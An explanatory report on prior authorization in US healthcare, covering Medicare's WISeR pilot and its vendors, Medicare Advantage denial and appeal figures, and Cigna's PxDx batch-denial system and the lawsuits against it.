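The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for the pilot's records in March 2026. On September 8, it released about 1,000 pages, which Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. More than 800 further pages followed on October 27, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026) in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

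The first batch shows that vendors missed the 72-hour deadline for many requests in the early months. One request went unanswered for 83 days. The second batch includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* summarizes the letters and the vendors' replies.

| Date | Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
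|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
| February 20 | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after CMS had extended the deadline to February 5 | None in the release |
| February 27 | Zyter | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
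| March 17 | Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

Only the letter to Virtix casts doubt on a vendor's denials. The others are about backlogs, missing letters and unfinished software. A rushed launch explains these problems better than the payment formula does, since CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it. Vendors earn nothing by approving requests slowly, and delays lower their quality scores. If a doctor gives up before the vendor decides, CMS has no denial to pay for.

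Innovaccer's case is the clearest evidence that delays and denials had different causes. About a month before the launch, the company warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request until the software was ready, because "auto-affirming is the only path available". This policy would earn the company nothing, since it isn't paid for approvals. Yet doctors in Ohio complained in March that patients in severe pain were waiting for answers. One had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that a provider needs to bill for an approved treatment. If Innovaccer was still approving every request by then, these patients were waiting on requests it already planned to approve.

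The tracking number may also explain why CMS and doctors describe the waits so differently. CMS told members of Congress that vendors were deciding within one to three days. The members replied in their June letter that this seemed to cover only the time to a decision, while doctors also have to wait for the tracking number. The regular contractor's system creates that number, which can take another 24 to 36 hours even when everything works.

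In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Only 16 hospitals took part, and they have a financial interest in the outcome. But KFF Health News reported that the University of Washington's medical system alone had nearly 100 patients waiting for back injections earlier in the year.

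Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours for his usual injection before learning that it now needed approval. He had to make the round trip again. Approval didn't guarantee payment, either. Jerry Sobel, a pain doctor near Phoenix, said in May that Medicare had yet to pay him for nine injections. A doctor in central Washington had a claim denied even though Virtix had approved the treatment, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

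Virtix told reporters that such challenges were natural in a pilot. CMS later required the company to submit a corrective action plan. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that CMS's findings concerned missed deadlines and other operational failures, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

### How many requests the vendors refused

Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. These counts do not show how many denials doctors later got reversed or how many were wrong.

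In Texas, where Cohere Health reviews requests, about 62% received initial approval early in the pilot. The approval rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures that the Medicare Policy Initiative cites. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had failed at the first stage, leaving 16% of all requests denied. Human review evidently mattered, but a first stage that holds up so many approvable requests also creates unnecessary work and delay.

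The final denial rate of 16% is about twice the 7.7% that Medicare Advantage insurers reported for 2024. But the Medicare Advantage figure covers all kinds of care, while CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. In its older reviews, which also cover a short list of suspect services, traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of requests in fiscal year 2024. The Texas rate is unremarkable by that standard, but Virtix's rate of more than half is over twice as high.

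The payment formula alone cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for every vendor. Virtix may have received more incomplete requests, applied Medicare's criteria more strictly, used faulty software or tried to earn more. Its denials deserve the closest scrutiny, but only an audit of individual cases could show which explanation is right.

Doctors suspect that some denials come from software that garbles or invents information. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness as a reason against the operation. In Arizona, a patient who needed an injection in the neck received a denial that referred to the middle of the back. A hurried human reviewer could have made either mistake, and CMS has not published accuracy results for the software.

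Jeremy Friese, the chief executive of Humata, said he had not heard of any such AI errors and that Humata's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. That figure leaves out requests that Humata thinks do not qualify, so it is not an overall approval rate. It also implies that 12% of qualifying requests have to wait.

In their June letter, the members of Congress asked CMS what share of refused requests ended in paid claims. That figure would help show how strong the incentive is, but CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot when they wrote.

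If a vendor refused valid requests in order to earn more, that would be a clearer case of reward hacking than CVS's choice of a threshold. CVS set its own target and kept the savings. CMS wants accurate decisions but pays for denials that stand, so a vendor could exploit the difference, harming both CMS and the patient. The letter to Virtix suggests that CMS did not want questionable denials. But when CMS updated its guide on May 1, about six weeks later, it made no operational changes and kept both the 25% rate and the 10% limit on the quality penalty. CMS says it may adjust payments for additional measures of performance.

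### Fewer treatments, and the price of skin substitutes

In the first study of the pilot's effects, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared electronic health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The effect shrank in the second three months.

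*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) includes a comparison with services that CMS had planned to cover in the pilot but postponed. Their use fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop in the services it did cover. Levin-Scherz notes that the data includes patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients alone may have been larger.

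Neprash said the study could not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed. If a patient asked for an injection in February and received it in April, the delay would lower the first quarter's total and raise the second's, which would help explain why the effect shrank. Doctors may also have learned how to get requests approved. A longer study could distinguish delayed treatments from those that never happened, but judging whether patients needed the treatments would require medical records or data on their later health.

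Prior authorization can cut spending without paying reviewers for denials. CMS's ambulance program did so through the regular contractors, which CMS reimburses for the cost of their reviews. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* finds no increase in hospital stays under the program, but unscheduled dialysis visits rose by about 19%, which suggests that some kidney patients missed rides to their regular treatment.

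WISeR can do little about the price of skin substitutes, the largest cause of rising spending on the services it covers. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of nationwide spending on those services in 2024, according to KFF. Spending on the other WISeR services combined rose 6.6% in five years, compared with 9.5% for Medicare's outpatient and physician services as a whole.

CMS's new fixed rate for most skin substitutes is $127.28 per square centimeter, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. The lower rate reduces what vendors can earn, because CMS calculates the benchmark at current prices. At the 2024 average of $21,200 per treatment, a denial would have earned a vendor up to $5,300 before the discount. If the whole bill fell in proportion to the new rate, a denial would earn about $460. The price cut therefore saves more than review is likely to save, and weakens vendors' incentive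 to refuse patients who need the product.

The remaining services are mostly pain treatments. Nationally, 86% of the people who received a WISeR service in 2024 had a pain treatment, and only 9% received a skin substitute. Most patients who encounter the pilot are therefore seeking services whose total cost was growing slowly before it began. Those services may still include plenty of waste, but they did not cause the surge in spending.

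### The GAO decision and the attempts at repeal

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that created WISeR before the pilot took effect. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) classifies the notice as a rule, which an agency must submit to both chambers. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance, that participation was voluntary, and that Medicare's coverage requirements had not changed.

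GAO answered that vendors volunteer for the pilot but doctors do not. A doctor can choose only whether the review happens before or after treatment. GAO also found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regular contractors to the vendors. GAO reasoned that the vendors' technology and pay could affect which claims Medicare approves even if the coverage criteria stay the same.

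GAO's decision was about procedure and does not establish that the pilot has caused wrongful denials. GAO said the pilot's effect on coverage decisions was still unclear, and that the law required it to consider what a rule could do before the results were known. It also noted that Medicare already pays some auditors a share of the money they recover. Those auditors review only claims that Medicare has already paid, so their mistakes can cost a provider money, but the patient has already been treated.

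The decision allowed Democrats to introduce a resolution on May 20 to repeal the pilot. The resolution needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but on July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines not to take it up (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had also opposed the pilot. A month before the vote, it approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare.

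That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. According to EFF, a CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services the pilot could add in later years. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center that runs the pilot, told KFF Health News that the agency was not currently considering changes to the list of services. The temporary spending law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the pilot's funding. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, Hanson notes.

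## What appeals reveal about wrong denials

A WISeR vendor keeps its payment for a denial, and a Medicare Advantage insurer keeps the money it saved, unless someone gets the denial reversed. In both programs, appeals are the main way an operator learns that it refused care a patient was entitled to. If a patient accepts the denial, the operator doesn't find out whether she needed the care.

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two reports on these denials. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term acute care and rehabilitation hospitals. Both examine June 2024 admission requests to 19 companies that insured 86% of Medicare Advantage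 members.

### Denials by company

The companies refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, 54% for rehabilitation hospitals and 65% for long-term acute care hospitals. They refused about 12,600 requests for the two kinds of hospital in one month, according to counts in TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that the three largest insurers refused these hospital requests more often than the other 16 did.

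| Company | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
| CVS | 51% | 80% |
| Other 16 companies | 41% | 42% |

*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, includes a letter to Humana that gives the company's rate for rehabilitation hospitals as 72%. This is probably a mistake, since Becker's, TechTarget and the Medicare Rights Center's *Largest MA Organizations Have Disproportionate Denial Rates for Some Post-Acute Care* all give that figure for long-term acute care hospitals.

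Some insurers denied few requests. Healthfirst denied 4% of rehabilitation requests, and denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23% across insurers. For-profit plans denied 13% of skilled nursing requests and nonprofit plans 8%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. HHS OIG thinks financial incentives may explain part of that gap. Differences in patients or in how carefully local hospitals choose whom to refer could also explain part of it.

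Two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July that the problem had, "if anything, intensified" since 2022. The company's figures offer little support for that claim. Its skilled nursing denial rate was 12.9%, compared with 12.6% in 2022, and its rates for the other two kinds of facility had fallen from their 2022 levels of 71.4% and 83.7%. The claim fits Humana better, since its skilled nursing denial rate more than doubled, from 6.3% to 13.5%.

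NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, processed half of all skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. NaviHealth therefore issued nearly 60% of the skilled nursing denials, and insurers reversed 97% of those that patients or providers appealed. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, blames the company's algorithm. But if UnitedHealth is right that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization a year before these requests, the figures would be explained by naviHealth's reviewers, its instructions or some other software.

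### What happened to 1,200 denials

Of every 10,000 requests for skilled nursing care, insurers denied 1,200. Patients or their providers appealed 216 of those denials (18%). Insurers reversed about 205 of the appealed denials (95%), or 17% of all denials, and upheld the remaining 11. No one appealed the other 984.

The number of wrong denials among the 1,200 depends almost entirely on those 984. The table counts reversed denials as wrong and upheld denials as correct.

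| Share of the 984 that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 1,200 denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 17% |
| 13% | 333 | 28% |
| 95%, as among the appealed cases | 1,140 | 95% |
| All | 1,189 | 99% |

Wrong denials could be anywhere from 2% to 12% of all 10,000 requests. The share could even be lower than 2%, because an insurer may reverse a denial that was reasonable when its reviewer made it. Some of the 984 patients may also have received care, since some providers will have sent a fuller request or persuaded the insurer's doctor by phone, and the appeal figures leave out both.

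The 95% can't be applied to all denials, because people don't choose at random whether to appeal. A hospital with limited staff will appeal the denials it expects to overturn, which makes the appealed cases stronger than the rest. But a patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal.

The best check on this is an audit that HHS OIG published in 2022. Its reviewers sampled denials from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them, and compared them with Medicare's coverage rules. They found that insurers should have approved 13% of the denied requests. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted in its 2024 report that, at that rate, insurers would have wrongly refused 84,812 requests over the whole year.

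In 2021, at about the time of the audit, patients and providers appealed 11% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. That is far higher than the 13% of denials that the audit found to be wrong. If the audit's rate still held, then of every 100 denials, at most 13 of the 89 that nobody appealed were wrong, or about 15%. The appealed cases were evidently much stronger than the others, at least across all kinds of care.

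However, the 13% figure is probably too low for nursing care. The audit found that post-acute care was one of the areas where wrongful denials were most likely. If 13% of the 1,200 skilled nursing denials had been wrong, that would be 156, but insurers reversed 205. Either insurers wrongly deny nursing care more often than other care, or some of the reversals did not correct a mistake.

### New documents and convenient reversals

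Insurers favor the second explanation. AHIP, their trade association, said that HHS OIG had mixed denials on medical grounds with denials over missing documents, out-of-network providers and excluded services. It added that insurers often reverse a denial because the provider has sent information missing from the first request (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). In such cases the patient qualified for care all along, but the reviewer could not have known. HHS OIG acknowledges that its data cannot show whether a particular denial was inappropriate, according to Healthcare Dive.

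The 2022 audit partly tested this argument. Insurers had told HHS OIG that some requests lacked enough documentation, but its reviewers found that the records already in the file were sufficient. Missing paperwork also doesn't easily explain why one insurer denied 0.4% of skilled nursing requests and another denied 23%. Some insurers may demand far more documents than others, but that would be their choice.

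One patient in the audit was recovering from a skin infection and pressure ulcers and could not walk or carry out daily activities. The insurer refused to pay for a skilled nursing facility, saying home care would be adequate, but later reversed the decision, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association.

An insurer may also reverse a denial to protect the plan's star rating, the quality score that CMS publishes. The rating suffers if the insurer upholds a denial and the independent reviewer then overturns it. KFF suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to concede the ones they get. A reversal would then reflect the risk to the rating more than the merits of the original denial.

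UnitedHealth's record is consistent with this. It received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them. Healthcare Dive says UnitedHealth largely drove the high overall rate, but the other companies must still have reversed about 92%. An insurer that reverses nearly every denial on appeal can hardly be using appeals to separate good denials from bad ones, so whether a patient got the care depended mostly on whether somebody filed an appeal.

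Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal. Those explanations would show how many reversals followed new documents or a change in the patient's condition, and how many corrected an error.

### Why more rehabilitation denials stand

Insurers reversed a much smaller share of appealed denials for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, but patients and providers appealed those denials more often, so the share of all denials reversed was similar.

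| Facility | Share of denials that went to appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The success rates may be lower because more of the original denials were correct. There is evidence of waste in this kind of care. Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* notes that AHIP cites a 2018 audit in which HHS OIG estimated that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for stays that were not reasonable and necessary. That was 84% of the spending the audit covered. CMS's *Inpatient Rehabilitation Hospitals & Inpatient Rehabilitation Units* puts the 2024 improper payment rate for inpatient rehabilitation in traditional Medicare at 29.4%, although a payment can also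 count as improper because of poor paperwork for a stay the patient needed.

But the rules are also harder to apply. HHS OIG called the rehabilitation criteria unclear in the title of a later audit, *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation*. Medicare's benefit manuals contain no admission criteria for long-term acute care hospitals, so insurers typically use criteria from outside companies, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. When a rule is vague, an insurer can defend a strict reading of it on appeal. An upheld denial may therefore mean only that the insurer's second reviewer read the rule the same way as its first.

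Price may also matter, because an insurer gives up more when it concedes an expensive case. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay in 2023, $24,000 for a rehabilitation stay and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term acute care hospital. An insurer that concedes fewer of the expensive cases has to face the independent reviewer more often. Roughly half of all appeals that reached that reviewer concerned rehabilitation hospitals, according to a 2023 analysis by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress.

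The success rate for rehabilitation appeals ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, and exceeded 80% at CVS, Elevance and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. The rate depends both on how accurate an insurer's first reviews are and on how willing it is to reverse them. This makes it a poor target for regulators to set on its own, because an insurer could lower it by rejecting more appeals instead of fixing its first reviews.

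### Who appeals

There is less evidence on who appeals than on how many people do. Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline are poorly equipped to appeal, and that the relatives who take over often face unfamiliar red tape during a family emergency. Nearly a third of calls to the Medicare Rights Center's national helpline last year were about denials, and many callers do not know how to begin an appeal. These accounts make it likely that isolated and confused patients appeal less often, but they do not measure the difference.

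The figures by facility suggest that the provider's financial interest also affects whether a denial is appealed. The share of denials appealed rises with the price of the stay, from 18% for skilled nursing to 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. A facility that stands to lose $43,000 has more reason to help with an appeal than one that stands to lose $16,000. But patients in long-term acute care hospitals are also sicker, which may make their doctors more insistent.

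Some of the people insurers refused most often would find it hardest to object. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. These residents needed a period of more intensive care, usually after a hospital stay. NaviHealth's denial rate for them was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

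According to LeadingAge, insurers gave two reasons for denying nursing home residents coverage. Some thought the residents could return to their nursing homes and receive occasional nursing or outpatient therapy there, which may well be right for some. Others said that people with severe conditions such as cognitive impairment could not "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Medicare's rules, under which skilled care can qualify for coverage even if it only slows a patient's decline. Residents with dementia depend on relatives or staff to make that argument.

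### An operator that learns only from appeals

Suppose an insurer judges its decisions by how many denials it later has to reverse. It denies 100 requests from patients whose children handle their paperwork, and 50 of those patients qualify for care. It also denies 100 requests from patients who live alone, and 60 of those patients qualify. If 40% of the wrongly refused patients with helpful children appeal and win, the insurer sees 20 errors. If only 5% of the wrongly refused patients who live alone appeal and win, it sees three.

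From this evidence the insurer would conclude that it judges people who live alone far more accurately, when in fact it judges them less accurately. A model trained on the reversals would learn to refuse more requests from people who live alone and approve more from the other group. Reversals would fall while wrong denials rose, which makes the number of reversals a hackable proxy as Skalse and colleagues define the term. This could happen without anyone intending it, and even without data on who lives alone, if other details in the records were associated with living alone.

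The savings push in the same direction. In 2022, a skilled nursing stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 and 30 days of home health visits about $1,907, so an insurer paying similar prices saves roughly $12,700 by approving only the home visits. If the patient has a 40% chance of appealing successfully, the expected saving is about $7,600. If the chance is 5%, the expected saving is about $12,100. The patient's need for care affects this sum only through her chance of winning an appeal. (The sum leaves out later hospital stays, penalties and the cost of handling the appeal, all of which make a denial less profitable.)

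In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict when patients or providers would appeal a denial of post-acute care, and which appeals would succeed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. An insurer could use such a model to deny care more often where it expected no appeal.

An insurer could also predict appeals for benign reasons. If a model predicts that a denial would be overturned on appeal, the insurer can approve the request at once and spare the patient the wait. The insurer could also forecast the number of appeals to decide how many staff it needs to answer them.

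Predicting whether an appeal would succeed helps a conscientious reviewer judge whether the denial is sound. But whether a particular patient will appeal has no bearing on whether she qualifies, and staffing requires only an estimate of the total number of appeals. Individual forecasts of who would appeal are therefore a concern if the insurer let them reach the people or software deciding requests. The existence of a working group does not establish that UnitedHealthcare did so, or that it ever built the model.

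An insurer can find its errors without waiting for complaints. In another case from the 2022 audit, an insurer had the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist, so its system treated the therapist as out-of-network and rejected a claim. According to APTA, the insurer noticed the error only when HHS OIG asked for its data. Random audits would catch more such errors. UnitedHealth's latest review of its own practices, released in November 2026, examined how the company writes its coverage criteria but left out how it applies them, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026) in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*.

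CMS does not yet routinely collect the data that would let it look for such errors itself. HHS OIG has recommended that CMS collect records of individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor that handled each one. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, and an update is due on December 7, 2026.

### Harm from refused and delayed care

Patients who win an appeal have usually still waited five or six days, and 17% of patients who appealed a skilled nursing denial waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center. Longer hospital stays increase the risk of infection, and Healthcare Dive cites studies suggesting that a longer wait for rehabilitation can leave patients needing more care afterwards. The senators' letter to UnitedHealthcare cites a 2026 systematic review by Jacob Murphy and colleagues, which found that delays from prior authorization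 were "associated with measurable patient harm". This association does not prove that the delays caused the harm, because sicker patients may also have requests that take longer to settle.

The June 2024 figures leave out decisions to end a stay already under way, the kind at issue in the Lokken lawsuit. Nursing facilities typically have to file two to four further requests during each stay, according to LeadingAge.

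Insurers reply that Medicare Advantage members do well overall, and some independent research supports this. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledges studies in which members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare but had equal or better outcomes. A 2018 study of patients with broken hips, for example, found that members were less likely to return to the hospital. These studies are good evidence that some post-acute care is unnecessary, but they mostly rely on data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing denials rose ninefold.

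AHIP also cites an analysis it commissioned from the data company Inovalon, which found that members had 71% fewer preventable hospitalizations than similar people in traditional Medicare. As Connole reports it, members also had "126 percent fewer" readmissions within 30 days, which is impossible. Even a sound comparison of the two programs would not answer the question about denials. Insurers approve 88% of skilled nursing requests, so members as a group could do well while the patients insurers refused did badly.

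A better test would compare the later health of patients whose requests happened to go to strict reviewers with that of similar patients whose requests went to lenient ones. HHS OIG plans to examine a sample of case files on requests for post-acute care. That should help show how many denials were wrong, including those nobody appealed, but measuring the harm would also require following the patients after the insurer's decision.

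## Human sign-off as a safeguard

Few patients appeal, so the clinician who signs a denial is usually the last person who can stop a wrong one. UnitedHealth, CVS, Cigna and CMS all point to that clinician when critics say that software is refusing care. How well this protects patients depends on how carefully the clinician reviews each case before signing. Cigna doctors spent about a second on each of several hundred thousand denials, according to internal documents.

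### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the few codes the software used will usually reach the same answer. To catch the software's mistakes, she needs the patient's record, including the notes and test results that it ignored or misread.

A reviewer also needs time to read the patient's file. In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a tool called Machine Assisted Prior Authorization after hearing that it cut the average review by six to ten minutes, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A doctor or nurse still had to verify that "the primary evidence is acceptable". The average review time doesn't show how the tool saved those minutes. It may have helped reviewers find the right page of a long file, which would not have hurt patients. But reviewers may also have stopped looking for evidence beyond what the tool showed them, in which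 case some patients may have lost care they qualified for.

The reviewer must also have the authority to approve the request herself, and she must not be penalized for doing so. NaviHealth's coordinators could approve more days of care, but each extension counted against their target. Judging reviewers by how many cases they close can have a similar effect, because opening each file takes time and reduces the number a doctor can close.

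Human reviewers can fail as a safeguard even when no software is involved. In December 2021, Humana told its reviewers in a presentation that long-term acute care hospitals were a "high-cost intervention" and urged them to ask "surprise questions" of the doctors requesting this care. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic, so part of the rise may have been a return to normal. But a law that only requires a human to make the decision would not have prevented the rest.

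### How PxDx worked

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks bills for cheap tests and treatments after the patient receives them. Cigna adopted it more than a decade ago. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who led the work, said his team had built a similar system earlier at UnitedHealthcare. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum revealed how PxDx worked in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

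Cigna listed the diagnoses that justify each test. Its software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on each bill against that list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial as medically unnecessary and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening any patient's file. One of them said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

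The documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 80 doctors full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which at the average speed would have taken her about 40 hours.

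The speed made many of these denials profitable. Former executives said an ordinary review, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor decides it, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. For small bills, it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It was paying every claim for the test without review, and estimated that with PxDx it would deny 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had required a $200 review, Cigna would have spent about $3.6 million to save $2.4 million. Cigna acknowledged in its presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but added the test to the list.

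Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had persistent bone pain in 2021, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had evidently consulted some records, but he applied a rule that made little sense for a first diagnosis.

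Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. It also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor could presumably have set a claim aside and asked for the file, but that would have made her look slower on the scorecard.

Regulators and patients treat a doctor's signature as a proxy for the doctor's judgment, which is usually reasonable because doctors tend to look at what they sign. PxDx produced signatures in bulk with almost no judgment behind them, so in that sense Cigna hacked a proxy that its regulators and members relied on. Cigna did not hack a proxy of its own, since it wanted to refuse these claims cheaply and the system did that.

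### Cigna's reply

In an undated public statement, Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost services and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software paid about 4.7 million claims over the same two months, which is convenient for doctors. But the 94% figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the claims Cigna denied.

Cigna also says that PxDx never denies care, because the patient has already had the test, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for the amount Cigna refuses to pay. This makes a PxDx denial much less dangerous than refusing a patient a nursing home bed. But the billing rule does not help patients who went outside the network, and a doctor who repeatedly goes unpaid for a test may stop ordering it.

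Cigna says that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. That is plausible when an employer pays its workers' claims and hires Cigna to run the plan. But when Cigna insures the members itself, it is the first to gain from a lower bill. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and had helped Cigna's profits.

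Cigna has said in court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but it has not published another. According to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides summarized their cases, Cigna says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That description does not mention the patient's medical record. According to Becker's report *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna also says it sent a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time. The former doctor who described the process gave the same number.

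Cigna's best argument is that reading the patient's record often would not change the decision. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, and the bill lists none of them, a doctor may need very little time to see that the test isn't covered. The provider can then resubmit the bill with an updated diagnosis code, and Cigna will pay automatically. But if a new code is enough to reverse the decision, neither the denial nor the payment depends on anyone checking what was wrong with the patient. The process also gives providers a reason to look for a code that Cigna will pay for.

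### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors used its PxDx algorithm to decide claims, so a medical director had made each decision, as its policies promised. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a policy promising a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

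At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors worked this way. He ruled that three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had received none, and the patients offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified specific plan terms that covered their tests. Like the nH Predict lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the case is now mainly about who made the decisions. The patients could win a change in how Cigna reviews claims without proving that any one test was necessary.

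Another patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Only one of them, Samantha Dababneh, still has a claim under California law. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides agreed that the patients would request class-action status by October 29 and the last reply would follow in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, shares documents and witnesses with the California case.

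### How software's advice sways experts

A reviewer with enough time and the full record may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. An insurer's doctor makes an error of omission if she never asks for a missing scan because the program didn't flag it.

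*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
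|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
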